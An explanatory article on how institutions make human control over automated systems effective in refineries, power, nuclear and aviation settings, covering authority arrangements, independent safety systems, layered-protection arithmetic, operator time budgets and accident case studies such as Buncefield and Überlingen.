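# Human-in-the-loop governance of automated systems in high-stakes physical industries

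## What human-in-the-loop governance means

Human-in-the-loop governance is the set of rules, powers, records and resources an institution uses to make a person's control over an automated system effective and accountable. Automation here means a device or system that independently performs a function a human formerly carried out, as defined in the chapter *Automation* of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard (FAA, 2003). In refineries, power grids, reactors, mines, aircraft, ships and driverless fleets, machines now do much of the moment-to-moment work, and a person on duty, the operator, approves, corrects or stops what they do. Companies and regulators count on the operator as a safeguard, but whether that safeguard works depends on much more than having someone on duty.

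### In, on and over the loop

The term "loop" comes from control engineering, where a controller measures a quantity, compares it with a target, acts to reduce the difference and measures again. Engineers who modelled manual control treated the human as one component of this loop. A pilot, for example, reads the gap between the aircraft's commanded and actual states and moves the controls to close it. Military planners later used "human in the loop" for drones and weapons, to distinguish a person who must order an attack from one who can only call it off. In machine learning, the phrase also covers people who label training examples or correct a model's outputs to improve the model. This last sense concerns how developers build a system, while the governance of a plant mostly concerns how people run one.

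A human is in the loop when a person must approve or take part in a decision before the system acts. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. "Over the loop" is a looser term for when a person sets the system's goals and limits, and decides whether to use it at all, but doesn't follow its individual actions. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) lists a similar term, "human in command", as the usual companion to "in the loop" and "on the loop". Humans are off the loop when nobody takes part in the system's decisions or oversees them.

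Which of these labels applies depends on where the boundary of the loop is drawn. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) illustrate this with an elevator in *Humans in the Loop*. If the task is moving the car to a requested floor, no human is in the loop, because elevator operators are gone. If the task includes choosing the floor, the passenger still makes most of the decisions. Crootof, Kaminski and Price define a human in the loop more broadly than the definition above, as any individual involved in a single, particular decision made with an algorithm. This includes many people whom others would place on the loop. They chose not to require that the person be effective because, in their view, the law regularly puts people into automated processes without making sure that they can do what they are there to do.

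### Inside a control room

A refinery furnace, for example, heats crude oil before it enters a distillation column. Sensors measure the oil's temperature at the furnace outlet, its flow through the tubes, and the pressure of the fuel gas. A local controller compares the outlet temperature with a set point (the target value, say 360 °C) and opens or closes the fuel valve slightly. It repeats this all day, faster and more consistently than a person could.

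The optimiser is software that sits above the controller. It uses the type of crude, product prices and equipment limits to calculate which set points would bring the most output or the lowest cost. In some plants it recommends new set points to the operator, and in others it sends them straight to the controllers.

The operator sits in a control room away from the furnace, in front of screens that cover it and many other pieces of equipment. Alarms go off when a measurement crosses a limit. The operator can change a set point, take a controller out of automatic mode and move the valve by hand, or shut the furnace down. The safety instrumented system typically has its own sensors, logic and shut-off valves. If the flow of oil falls so low that the tubes could overheat, this system cuts off the fuel automatically. Engineers keep it separate so that a fault in the optimiser or the controller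 does not disable the last protection as well.

Engineers call this equipment operational technology and commonly draw it as a stack, with field devices at the bottom, then local controllers, then supervisory systems and operator screens, and business networks on top. In December 2025, national cyber-security agencies led by CISA in the United States and ASD's ACSC in Australia published *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*. According to the guidance, predictive machine-learning models typically work in the operational layers, for instance to detect early signs of equipment trouble, while large language models typically stay in the business layers. The agencies advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and they warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice.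 They also write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

Asking whether "the plant" has a human in the loop is too coarse, because one person in this room can have several relations to the loop at once. The operator is in the loop for the set point where the optimiser only recommends changes, but on the loop for the fuel valve, which the controller moves automatically. The managers who set the optimiser's objective are over the loop. When the safety instrumented system trips the furnace, everyone is off the loop by design.

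### The four stages a machine can take over

A finer question is which part of the work the machine does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided it into four classes of function, which any designer can automate separately and to a different extent:

1. Gathering information. The sensors collect temperatures and flows, work that an operator once did by walking the plant and reading gauges.
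2. Analysing it. Software estimates how much soot or coke has built up in the furnace tubes, or predicts where the temperature will be in ten minutes.
3. Choosing an action. The optimiser selects a new set point.
4. Carrying it out. The controller moves the valve.

A plant can fully automate the first and fourth stages but very little of the third. In many older control rooms, instruments take the readings and valves move automatically, but a person decides what to do. Adding an optimiser moves the third stage to software, which raises the degree of automation without any visible change in the plant.

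At the choosing stage, small differences in wording matter a great deal. PetroWiki, the reference wiki of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, gives drilling and production engineers a revised, eight-step version of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. At step five the computer chooses an action and performs it if the human approves. At step six it performs the action unless the human disapproves. At step seven it acts and then informs the human. Steps five and six could show the same operator the same recommendation on nearly identical screens. But if the computer recommends heating a furnace while the operator is on the telephone, the furnace gets hotter only at step six. The human moves from in the loop to on the loop when the computer no longer waits for approval and acts unless it is stopped.

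Automating a stage also changes the work left to people. Parasuraman and colleagues write that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and that it can add new demands of coordination. An operator who used to choose set points now has to judge the optimiser's choice, which requires knowing which factors the optimiser includes and which it leaves out.

### From supervision to governance

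Supervision, which needs only a person who watches, becomes governance when an institution gives that person defined powers, enough time, the relevant information, the competence to use it, and a duty to answer for what they do.

In a hypothetical example, two refineries buy the same optimiser. At both, the software proposes raising the furnace outlet temperature by four degrees, and the operator must press a button marked "approve" before the change is made.

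In the first refinery, written rules let the operator refuse any proposal without asking the production manager. A proposal lapses if nobody acts on it within fifteen minutes. The screen shows the forecast temperature of the tube walls, the reasons for the change and the measurements the software lacks beside the button. The operator has trained on proposals that the trainers knew were wrong. Each week an engineer reviews a sample of approvals and refusals with the shift, and the operators explain each decision.

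The second refinery also has the button and an operator. A new proposal replaces the last one every minute or so, and the screen shows only the new temperature. Nobody has explained to the operator how the optimiser works. The operator needs a manager's consent to refuse a proposal, and managers rank shifts by output. No one asks about an approval until a tube bursts and the company looks up who gave it.

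Both refineries have a human in the loop in the basic sense that a person must approve before the system acts. Stricter definitions, as Crootof and colleagues note, require meaningful involvement and exclude a person who rubber-stamps the machine's decisions. The second refinery's operator would hardly meet them. Only the first refinery has governance, and the difference comes mostly from decisions made outside the control room about rules, training budgets, staffing and how managers measure performance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats oversight as a problem of organisational design first and interface design second. Its five principles are role clarity, competence, authority, information and accountability. Its test of authority is whether operators working under a throughput target can override the machine without harming their careers.

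*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), written partly in response to the human-oversight requirement in the European Union's AI Act, gives a more detailed account. It defines oversight as a deliberate activity, meaning that an organisation has to assign it to particular people, train them and give them a place in its structure. To monitor well, those people need relevant and timely signals, and the ability to notice them and interpret them correctly. To intervene well, they need permission, skill, willingness, a correct picture of the situation, coordination with colleagues and an action that is feasible at that moment. The operator in the second refinery lacks nearly all of these. Willingness is the least obvious requirement and perhaps the easiest for a company to destroy, because a ranking table is enough to remove it.

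Gaube and colleagues also separate three layers of oversight. People in the real-time layer correct or halt single outputs. People in the systemic layer look at behaviour over many cases, and redesign or retrain the system. People in the compliance layer enforce laws and contracts. At the furnace, an operator who keeps refusing the same bad proposal needs to be able to report it to someone with the power to have the optimiser fixed. Otherwise the operator will have to keep correcting the same fault by hand.

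The framework grew out of a seminar of specialists from several disciplines, and its accompanying template has been tried out on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. The exercise revealed weaknesses in oversight, such as a risk in the hiring case that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. This supports using the framework as a checklist, but the exercise did not measure how much each condition reduces accidents in a plant. The evidence for that has to come from older research on human operators and automation.

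### What the human is there to do

Even a well-equipped operator needs to know what their job is. Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers who insist on a human in the loop rarely say what they want the human to accomplish, and they set out nine roles the human could serve. They call the list illustrative, and it covers courts and welfare offices as well as machinery.

| Role | What the person is there for | What it could look like in a physical industry |
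|---|---|---|
| Corrective | To fix errors, fit a general answer to an unusual case, or counter bias | An operator rejects a set point because a sensor has drifted |
| Resilience | To act as a backstop, or stop the system, when automation fails | A pilot takes over from a failing autopilot |
| Justificatory | To give reasons for a decision | A grid operator explains why one district lost power |
| Dignitary | To show respect for the people whom a decision affects | A manager, and not a program, suspends a driver |
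| Accountability | To carry legal or moral responsibility | A named operator signs each approval |
| Stand-in | To demonstrate that someone has done something about the risks | A company shows visitors a staffed monitoring desk |
| Friction | To slow the system down | A restart waits for a signature |
| Warm body | To preserve a human job | A labour agreement keeps a second person in the cab |
| Interface | To link the system with its users | A dispatcher passes the software's instructions to crews |

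In plants and vehicles, the human's corrective, resilience and accountability roles matter most. Protecting dignity matters less when the decision concerns a valve, and Crootof and colleagues make the same point about systems that cut energy use or predict when sewers need maintenance.

One person often fills several roles, and each role has different requirements. Someone responsible for correcting errors must be able to change the result. Someone who has to justify a decision needs to understand how the machine reached it, but doesn't need the power to alter it. The three authors observe that someone who is there to absorb blame perhaps only needs to be present. The second refinery's arrangement is useless for correcting errors, but it works well for giving the company someone to blame after an accident, and it costs less than the first refinery's. A company that never specifies which role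 it has in mind can drift from one arrangement to the other without anyone deciding to.

Fear of blame can also directly discourage operators from correcting the system. If an operator must justify every refusal but never an approval, approving is the safe choice for the operator, even if it damages the furnace.

Crootof and colleagues borrow two terms for this pattern. A "liability sponge" is a person who takes on the legal and moral liability for an accident. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who, by taking on that liability, protects the technology and the more distant people who designed, bought or deployed it. Their condition for holding the human responsible is that the person had "the power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision.

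In August 2017, the destroyer USS John McCain was in a collision that killed ten sailors. The captain had been running the ship's new navigation system in manual mode because it was prone to errors. He did not know that this mode removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer steering from one station to another without realising it. A notice showed which station was steering, but the type was so small that neither helmsman realised the wrong one had control. The Navy found the captain at fault and charged him with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system. The captain was responsible for his ship and chose manual mode, but other people had left him without the information he needed to understand that choice.

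Other roles also conflict. A person whose role is to add friction does it well by taking time, while a person serving as a backstop in an emergency may have only seconds. Crootof and colleagues argue that job protection is often presented as error correction, which obscures the alternative of requiring the algorithm to perform better.

They also warn more broadly of the "MABA-MABA trap", named after the old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", in which policymakers add a human to make up for an algorithm's weakness as though the strengths of the two would simply add together. They recommend that regulators address the combined system instead, and cite American railway rules as an example. Those rules apply to the designers of systems that automatically stop trains. Designers must allow for an operator's limited capacity to process information, keep the operator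 in the loop for at least thirty minutes at a time, and ensure that the operator stays aware of the situation.

### What the arrangement requires

The operator needs several things from the owner to correct errors, act as a backstop and fairly answer for the result. The most basic is authority, which means settling before trouble starts which decisions belong to the operator, which to the optimiser and which to the safety instrumented system. The operator also needs enough time and information to use that authority, and a mandate to choose between goals, because an optimiser designed to maximise output will sometimes recommend what a cautious person would refuse, and refusing costs money. Finally, there needs to be a record of what the system did, and of what the operator saw and did, so that people can learn from the decision and judge it fairly.

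Some requirements become pressing only as the automation improves. Operators have to stay attentive through long stretches in which nothing goes wrong. They also have to keep the skill to run the equipment by hand even though they rarely use it, a difficulty the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). A person who supervises many machines from a distance must not be given more than they can follow. The owner also needs proof that the arrangement works under realistic conditions, because an inspector who looked only for an approval button would find one in both refineries.

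## How authority is divided between operator, optimiser and safety system

To divide authority between people and software, an owner has to decide, for every action, whether the software needs a person's consent and what happens if nobody answers. The second decision is easy to neglect, but requests can go unanswered when operators are dealing with other alarms or away from their desks.

### Five ways to divide a decision

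The arrangements below run from the least to the most that software may do alone.

| Arrangement | What brings the operator in | If nobody answers | Actions it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system advises | A recommendation, which the operator must carry out by hand | Nothing changes | Slow decisions that depend on facts the software lacks |
| It acts after approval | A request for consent | Nothing changes | Slow actions that are hard to undo |
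| It acts unless vetoed | A notice with a countdown | The action goes ahead | Fairly slow actions that are easy to undo |
| It acts within fixed limits | An alarm at a limit, or the operator's own checks | It carries on inside the limits | Fast, frequent, reversible adjustments |
| It acts and nobody can override it | A notice after the event | The action has already happened | Emergencies too fast for a person, where stopping is safe |

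When the refinery furnace is running at 360 °C, an optimiser that only advises might recommend 364 °C on a display and leave the operator to enter the new temperature. A busy operator often won't, so the company loses some of the benefit, but the software cannot raise the temperature by itself. Advice also suits decisions such as when to take the furnace out of service for cleaning, because the operator may know that the maintenance crew is away that week.

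Requiring human approval before a system acts works when waiting is safe, as it usually is before restarting a unit or cutting power to a district, but works badly when delay is dangerous. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller et al., 2025) describes the Notre-Dame fire of April 2019 as such a case. The detection system sent the word "fire" to the cathedral's monitoring office without an exact location. In France, fire alarms never call the fire brigade automatically, to avoid false callouts, so someone had to check first. The employee on duty, alone and on his third day, sent a guard, who climbed to the wrong attic. The employee then phoned his manager but got no answer. More than thirty minutes passed between the first detection and the call to the fire brigade. If the alarm had gone to the fire brigade automatically after ten minutes unless someone cancelled it, the confusion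 would probably have mattered much less.

Approval also becomes a weaker check when a supervisor has too much to approve. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes a maintenance workflow in which AI drives each step and a supervisor approves the move to the next, while monitoring a large number of alerts from many machines. According to the paper, this workflow does not keep plant operators, who have the relevant knowledge and experience, in the loop.

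With a veto, the system acts unless the operator objects before a countdown ends, even if nobody is there to object. That is reasonable for a four-degree temperature rise that someone can reverse an hour later, but a poor choice for anything permanent. The countdown also has to fit within the time budget, which runs from the first usable sign of a problem to the last moment when action can still prevent harm.

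Fixed limits let the software make many small changes without approval for each one. Engineers might allow it to set the furnace temperature between 355 and 365 °C, changing it by no more than one degree a minute. But separate limits do not rule out bad combinations. A temperature near the top of its range and an oil flow near the bottom of its own may each be acceptable, yet together overheat the tubes. The owner also needs to decide what the software does at a limit, for instance whether it holds its last setting or hands over to a simpler controller.

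An automatic action that nobody can override makes sense when a person would react too slowly and a mistaken stop would cost only money. It is much harder to give a machine final authority over an aircraft in flight than over a furnace, because a furnace has an obvious safe state, with the fuel off, and the aircraft has no safe state that simple.

### A formal account from computability theory

Chiodo and colleagues sort arrangements by how much a person can change the result. They borrow the idea of an oracle machine, an idealised computer that can pause, put a question to an outside source and carry on with the answer. In their version, the software and its workflow are the machine and the human is the oracle. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different final outputs. The person can also stop the machine, but stopping does not count as an output.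 This gives three types:

- **Trivial monitoring.** The machine asks no real queries. It computes what mathematicians call a total function, whose result doesn't depend on the human, who can only let it finish or stop it.
- **Endpoint action.** The machine asks one real query at the end, and the answer is the output. This corresponds to a "many-one reduction".
- **Involved interaction.** The machine may ask any number of real queries, with no maximum fixed in advance, and continues its work after each answer. This corresponds to a "Turing reduction" that is not also a many-one reduction.

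At the furnace, an operator who can only accept or reject a set point of 364 °C is a trivial monitor. An operator who chooses from several set points is taking an endpoint action. In an involved interaction, the operator might report sensor drift, see the optimiser recalculate, and then ask it to allow for a change of crude.

The paper favours involved interaction on mathematical grounds. With the same human as its oracle, a machine that can ask repeatedly can solve more problems than one that asks once, and an owner usually can't replace the human with a more capable oracle. Repeated questions also expose intermediate steps in which the person might catch an error, but they make it harder to work out afterwards how each human answer contributed to the result. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable. The trade-off is probably milder in a refinery, where an operator may make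 only a few changes and the control system can log each one, than in a long conversation with a language model.

The definitions help expose sham participation. If an optimiser prompts the operator to rate the quality of the crude but does not use the answer, it has made no real query. According to the paper, this is difficult to verify in practice, because it is easier to show that a human is in the loop than to show how much the human will be asked to do.

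The classification treats both approval and veto as trivial monitoring, because in both the person can only let an action proceed or stop it. The difference matters in a physical plant, because when the operator is away, an action that needs approval does not happen, while one that is only subject to veto goes ahead. The classification also models the person as an oracle that answers instantly, which operators cannot do. Chiodo and colleagues do acknowledge human limits, noting that twenty yes-or-no questions are mathematically equivalent to one choice among more than a million options, which nobody could manage. The label "trivial" also understates the power to shut down a furnace, and a footnote in the paper concedes that a person who can only stop the machine may have a crucial safety role.

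The paper groups failures into five categories: the AI itself, the workflow, the interface, the human, and outside pressures such as bad laws. Trivial monitoring is especially prone to fatigue, automation bias and reluctance to stop a process. In endpoint action, the risk is concentrated in one moment, when a confusing display or a late notification can ruin the decision. In involved interaction, roles can become unclear, and many small exchanges can look like engagement without much effect on the output.

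One of its examples of trivial monitoring is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018. The car's software first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept misclassifying her, and it didn't warn the driver until 0.2 seconds before. The driver had been looking down, allegedly at a phone. Several categories of failure combined here. The driver needed an earlier warning and a job that didn't consist of waiting, and a more involved interaction would hardly have helped. The taxonomy is a reasonable checklist, but it can't show which failures are most common because it draws on three incidents, all chosen because they went wrong.

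### Why the safety system stands apart

Process plants keep the safety instrumented system separate from both the operator and the optimiser, because either can cause an emergency. An optimiser set to increase output will often run equipment close to its limits, and operators sometimes open the wrong valve.

IEC 61511 is the main international standard for safety systems in the process industries. Its first edition (International Electrotechnical Commission, 2003) requires the safety system to be independent of any ordinary control system that does not itself meet the standard. The two systems may exchange information if this does not compromise safety. They may not share a sensor or valve unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable, because one broken device could both cause an emergency and disable the response to it.

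By design, an operator can start a shutdown but ordinarily cannot cancel one in progress. The standard normally requires a manual shutdown control, such as an emergency stop button, that bypasses the safety system's logic. Once the safety system has acted, the equipment stays in its safe state until someone resets it. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) also describes interlocks, which block dangerous actions by either the operator or the control system.

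In practice the separation is incomplete, because technicians need to bypass parts of a safety system to test them. If they forget to remove a bypass, the plant runs without that protection. The standard therefore requires owners to specify how staff will clear bypasses, and it suggests an alarm while one is in place. Owners also have to set a maximum rate of false trips, which interrupt production and so give managers a reason to favour bypasses.

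### The arithmetic of layered protection

Engineers estimate what these protections are worth with a method called layer of protection analysis. In its simplest form, they multiply the frequency of a dangerous event by the probability that each layer of protection fails when needed. Suppose a dangerous event happens once a year, the operator fails to deal with it 1 time in 10, and the safety system fails 1 time in 100:

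1 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000 accidents a year, or one accident in 1,000 years.

*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, British guidance written after the Buncefield explosion of 2005, gives a fuller formula. It also includes factors for the conditions an event needs to develop and for circumstances such as ignition, then sums the results over every initiating event. The figure for the operator is not pessimistic, since HSE gives a 1 in 10 chance of failure as typical for a well-designed system and 1 in 100 as the best that exceptional care might achieve.

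Multiplying is valid only if the layers fail independently. Now suppose that the operator's alarm and the safety system read the same level gauge, and that the gauge is stuck 1 time in 100 when a dangerous event occurs. If it is stuck, both layers fail together. If it is working, they fail as often as before:

1/100 + (99/100 × 1/1,000) ≈ 0.011 accidents a year, or one accident in about 91 years.

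Because the layers here are not independent, the expected interval between accidents is 91 years instead of 1,000. Accidents are therefore eleven times as frequent, and training the operator hardly helps. Cutting the operator's failure rate from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 would lengthen the interval only to 99 years. With independent layers, the same improvement would lengthen it from 1,000 years to 10,000.

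The result is far worse if the ordinary controller also uses this gauge, because a stuck gauge can then start the dangerous event. If one event in five starts that way, the alarm and the safety system have already failed in all of those cases. Even if the layers are perfectly independent in the other cases, there will be an accident about every five years. The fuel-storage guidance therefore does not let companies count a layer separately if it shares a component with another layer or with the initiating event.

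The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the British regulators' account of the causes of the accident, describes how petrol was flowing into a tank at the Buncefield depot early on 11 December 2005 when the tank's gauge stopped registering the rising level. The tank had three alarms, set at successively higher levels, but all of them depended on that gauge, so none sounded. Control room staff routinely worked to the alarms, and the supervisor did not realise that the tank was overfilling.

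A separate high-level switch should have closed the valves. It needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, but the contractors who installed it apparently thought the padlock was only for preventing tampering, and left it off. More than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped before the vapour exploded, injuring over forty people. The switch and the gauge were separate devices and failed for different technical reasons, but the same site management was responsible for both, and it had not responded effectively to a gauge that had been sticking intermittently since August. Keeping a safety device separate from the control system gives limited protection if the company responsible for both maintains them badly.

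### The limit on credit for people and control systems

A company could make its risk calculation look better by claiming that its operators or control systems almost never fail, but IEC 61511 restricts such claims. Under the standard's first edition, the company must give an ordinary control system that doesn't meet the standard a risk reduction factor below ten, which means assuming that it fails more than 1 time in 10. When an alarm reaches the operator through such a system, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* limits the combined risk reduction from the alarm and the operator's response to a factor of ten.

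According to Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017), if the control system starts a dangerous sequence, a company can count at most one protective layer that works through a control system of this kind, or two if something else starts the sequence. Each layer must be independent of the cause and of the other layer. A backup controller on standby does not qualify, because the same fault could disable both it and the main controller. The second edition also calls for a human reliability analysis if a company claims that an operator's action reduces risk by a factor of more than ten.

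According to HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, an alarm function that reduces risk by more than a factor of ten is itself a safety instrumented system, and the operator is part of that system.

An optimiser that sends set points through the ordinary control system would presumably fall under the same limits. Neither a good record of saving energy nor human monitoring would entitle the owner to remove a protective layer. In these calculations, human monitoring counts as reducing risk by a factor of ten at most, unless the company can justify a higher figure.

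### Überlingen, where two authorities disagreed

Independent protections can also give contradictory orders. On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev Tu-154 were converging near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that coordinates its orders, called resolution advisories, between aircraft so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. The Swiss air traffic controller had seen the danger and told the Tupolev crew to descend. TCAS then ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

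The cockpit timeline from BFU, the German accident investigation bureau, records the confusion in the Tupolev. One crew member pointed out that the system "says 'climb'", while another said of the controller, "He is guiding us down." The controller repeated the instruction more urgently. According to *T154 / B752, en-route, Uberlingen Germany, 2002*, the crew acknowledged him without mentioning the advisory to climb. The Tupolev descended, and so did the Boeing, whose crew were following their own advisory. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) lists 71 deaths.

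Either authority alone would probably have kept the aircraft apart. The Tupolev crew followed the controller at a time when national authorities disagreed about which instruction took priority. Learmount, reporting for *Flight International*, found that the Russian authorities gave priority to the controller, unlike those in Western Europe and North America. Several Western pilots said they would probably have obeyed the controller too, even though they knew their procedures required the opposite. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the BFU found the international rules ambiguous, and that national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them differently.

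The danger was already known. When the collision happened, EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, was preparing *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), which urged all crews to follow the advisories. The first incident it listed involved a controller's instruction that contradicted an advisory.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) later settled the order of authority. Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, written for pilots, notes that ICAO now agrees with the American practice of following TCAS over the controller. Once a pilot reports an advisory, controllers must stop trying to redirect the aircraft until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. The pilot still flies the aircraft, so TCAS technically only advises, but its advice takes precedence over the controller's instructions. This makes sense because TCAS coordinates the two aircraft's movements,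 while a controller may not know what TCAS has told the pilots to do.

### Learned controllers in working plants

Most industrial AI has limited authority. *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control*, a paper from October 2026, describes current industrial control as still mainly "AI-assisted". Companies embed specialised modules, such as visual inspection, in conventional control logic, or use generative AI to help write control programs and diagnose faults. The paper proposes systems designed around AI from the start, and presents a demonstration. Some plants, however, have already let software operate equipment directly, using a control strategy it learned from data or simulation.

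In 2016, software from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, recommended changes to the cooling equipment in Google's data centres, and operators carried them out. In 2018, DeepMind and Google announced a version that controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes, it read thousands of sensors and looked for the actions that would use the least energy within a set of safety constraints, discarding any whose effects it could not predict with enough confidence. The data centre's local control system then checked the chosen actions against its own constraints before carrying them out. Operators could switch from AI control back to conventional rules at any time. The developers reported average energy savings of around 30 per cent, even though they had deliberately restricted the software's operating range.

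A chemical plant in Japan went through a similar progression. In early 2022, the control company Yokogawa and the chemical maker JSR used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward, to run a distillation column for 35 consecutive days. Operators had previously adjusted the valves by hand because conventional automatic control could not manage them well enough. ENEOS Materials, which had taken over that part of JSR's business, formally adopted the controller in 2023 after about a year of further use. The companies reported that it used about 40 per cent less steam than manual control.

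Cooling and distillation are good candidates for this much autonomy because they change over minutes, a person can usually reverse a poor set point, and operators can return to an older method of control. DeepMind's local checks and exit route are also the sort of limits on active AI control that the cyber-security agencies ask of owners in their 2025 guidance. However, the energy savings come from the companies' own announcements and are evidence of good control more than of good governance. Data on how often operators took back control, and whether they were right to, would be more useful for judging governance.

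### Moving from in the loop to on the loop

*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with eighteen senior practitioners in March and April 2026, in industries including energy, cars, defence and banking. Nearly all described a human in the loop as the current default. Many expected the gradual transfer of authority to continue, with people moving onto the loop, but few organisations had made that move. No respondent described an organisation where people only set goals and constraints.

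A consultant on underwater vehicles said, "For the energy industry, I wholeheartedly support human in the loop," but thought that some elements could already have a human on the loop, and that companies could "incrementally release the human" as they gained confidence in a system. A respondent at a renewable energy provider wanted AI kept separate from the rest of the system, and recommended that colleagues "box it in and prove it".

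Other respondents described obstacles that better software would not remove. The defence surveillance respondent said that national law, more than technology, kept humans responsible for lethal decisions. A software architect for driver-assistance systems said that methods for proving such systems safe were several steps behind their deployment. A telecoms architect argued that the AI that produces safeguards should be separate from the AI those safeguards apply to, since otherwise "you test what you implemented and not what you should". The process engineer gave a similar reason for an independent safety system.

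Bosch and colleagues propose, based on their interviews, that an AI system's authority should match the organisation's ability to test it, trust its data, contain it and oversee it. Too much authority is dangerous, and too little wastes the money spent on safeguards. They offer this as a hypothesis, which the interviews can't establish. The study mainly concerns generative AI in software engineering, and only two of its eighteen respondents worked in energy.

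An underwater-vehicle consultant had seen engineers extend a vehicle's autonomy without first repeating the controlled tests. In a later trial, the $5 million vehicle went off course after its third obstacle and triggered its own kill switch.

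## Whether the operator has the time and information to act

Authority to shut down a furnace is of little use if the tubes burst before the operator has worked out what is wrong. An operator can serve as a safeguard only if the time available is longer than the time they need to diagnose the problem and act. The plant's owner can estimate both in advance.

### The time budget

The time needed to correct a problem has five parts: noticing it, diagnosing it, deciding what to do, doing it, and waiting for the plant to respond. Steel, for example, stays hot after the fuel valve closes. Training can shorten the diagnosis and clear rules can shorten the decision, but the plant's response time depends on physics.

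Suppose that a pump feeding the refinery furnace begins to fail. The oil flow drops, though not far enough to trip the safety instrumented system, and the tubes will burst ten minutes after the first alarm. The operator is busy with another unit and takes two minutes to notice. Diagnosis takes five minutes, because a faulty flow meter would give the same reading and a colleague has to walk to the pump to check a gauge. The operator needs one minute to decide to cut the fuel and one minute to do it. The tubes then need three minutes to cool to a safe temperature:

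2 + 5 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 12 minutes needed, with 10 available.

Cooling takes three minutes, so the operator must cut the fuel by minute seven to prevent harm, but needs nine minutes to do it. Even someone who decided and acted instantly would finish only as the tubes burst. No operator, however skilled, can protect against this fault. A company that assumed the operator would stop nine in ten such events, as in the earlier layer-of-protection calculation, would underestimate the accident rate tenfold.

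The operator's time to act also starts later than the fault. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* separates the delay before the first cue reaches the operator from the time for diagnosis and the time for carrying out the response. If the pump had been failing for four minutes before the alarm, no one in the control room could have used those minutes. An alarm set at a higher flow would recover some of them and might improve safety more than another training course.

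### When a nuclear plant may rely on a person

Nuclear regulators have a formal test for whether an operator has enough time to act, because a reactor's safety analysis sometimes depends on someone taking an action by hand, such as opening a valve. They call this a credited manual action. Most reactor safety systems are automatic, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved manual alternatives in a few cases where the owner could justify them.

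A 1982 estimate by NRC staff gives one reason for the preference. According to NRC's *Item B-17*, the staff assumed that trained operators would fail about 1 time in 100 in the stressful early part of an emergency and 1 time in 1,000 later on, while automatic controls would fail 1 time in 10,000. They warned that a more detailed analysis could change their cost-benefit result by a factor of ten to a hundred. HSE also thinks that 1 failure in 100 is the best that exceptional care can achieve in a process plant. The NRC eventually closed the issue without requiring more automation, on the grounds that plants had since improved their training, simulators and emergency procedures.

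The American Nuclear Society publishes the main US standard on the subject, ANSI/ANS-58.8. Its 1994 edition, *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, set the minimum time that designers had to allow for operators to respond. Designers had to automate any action needed sooner. The minimum times were deliberately longer than operators should normally need. An earlier edition also ruled out any manual action in which a single wrong manipulation would take the plant beyond its design requirements.

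In 1995, the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) advised against relying on the standard's 1994 edition because its technical basis was not available for review, according to the committee's letter *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000). In March 2000, the committee still wanted to see an evaluation. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how to calculate, validate and track the time requirements of manual actions.

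The NRC's approach relies more on demonstration. *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852, 2007) covers the actions staff take outside the control room when there is a fire. It defines the time available as the period between the cue for an action and the harm that would follow if nobody acted. The plant's owner compares this with the time needed for diagnosis and implementation, which includes fetching tools, travelling to the equipment and checking that the action worked.

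An action is feasible if people can complete it within the time available. It is reliable if different crews can do so repeatedly, with a high success rate, under varying conditions. An action that a crew completes in time in only one of three attempts is feasible but not reliable.

The NRC wants extra time because drills omit conditions that can slow people down in a real fire. A door may be locked or a handwheel stiff. Smoke may force people to wear breathing apparatus, which some tolerate better than others, and the person who should act may be at the far end of the site. An expert panel convened for an abandoned NRC rule suggested doubling the demonstrated time, so that an action taking 15 minutes in a drill would need 30 available. NUREG-1852 presents the doubling as an illustration and says owners need not always use it. The furnace operator, who was already two minutes short without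 any margin, would need 24 minutes if the time were doubled.

NRC (2016), in Chapter 18 of its review plan for reactors, sets out a broader test:

1. The owner estimates the time available from the plant's behaviour, and the time required from a documented sequence of actions by the minimum crew.
2. A separate group checks the estimate, for instance with mock-ups or walk-throughs.
3. Operating crews perform the action on a full simulator in real time. Their average time must not exceed the estimate, and every crew must finish within the time available with the margin added.
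4. The owner keeps monitoring whether staff can still do it, since equipment, procedures and training all change.

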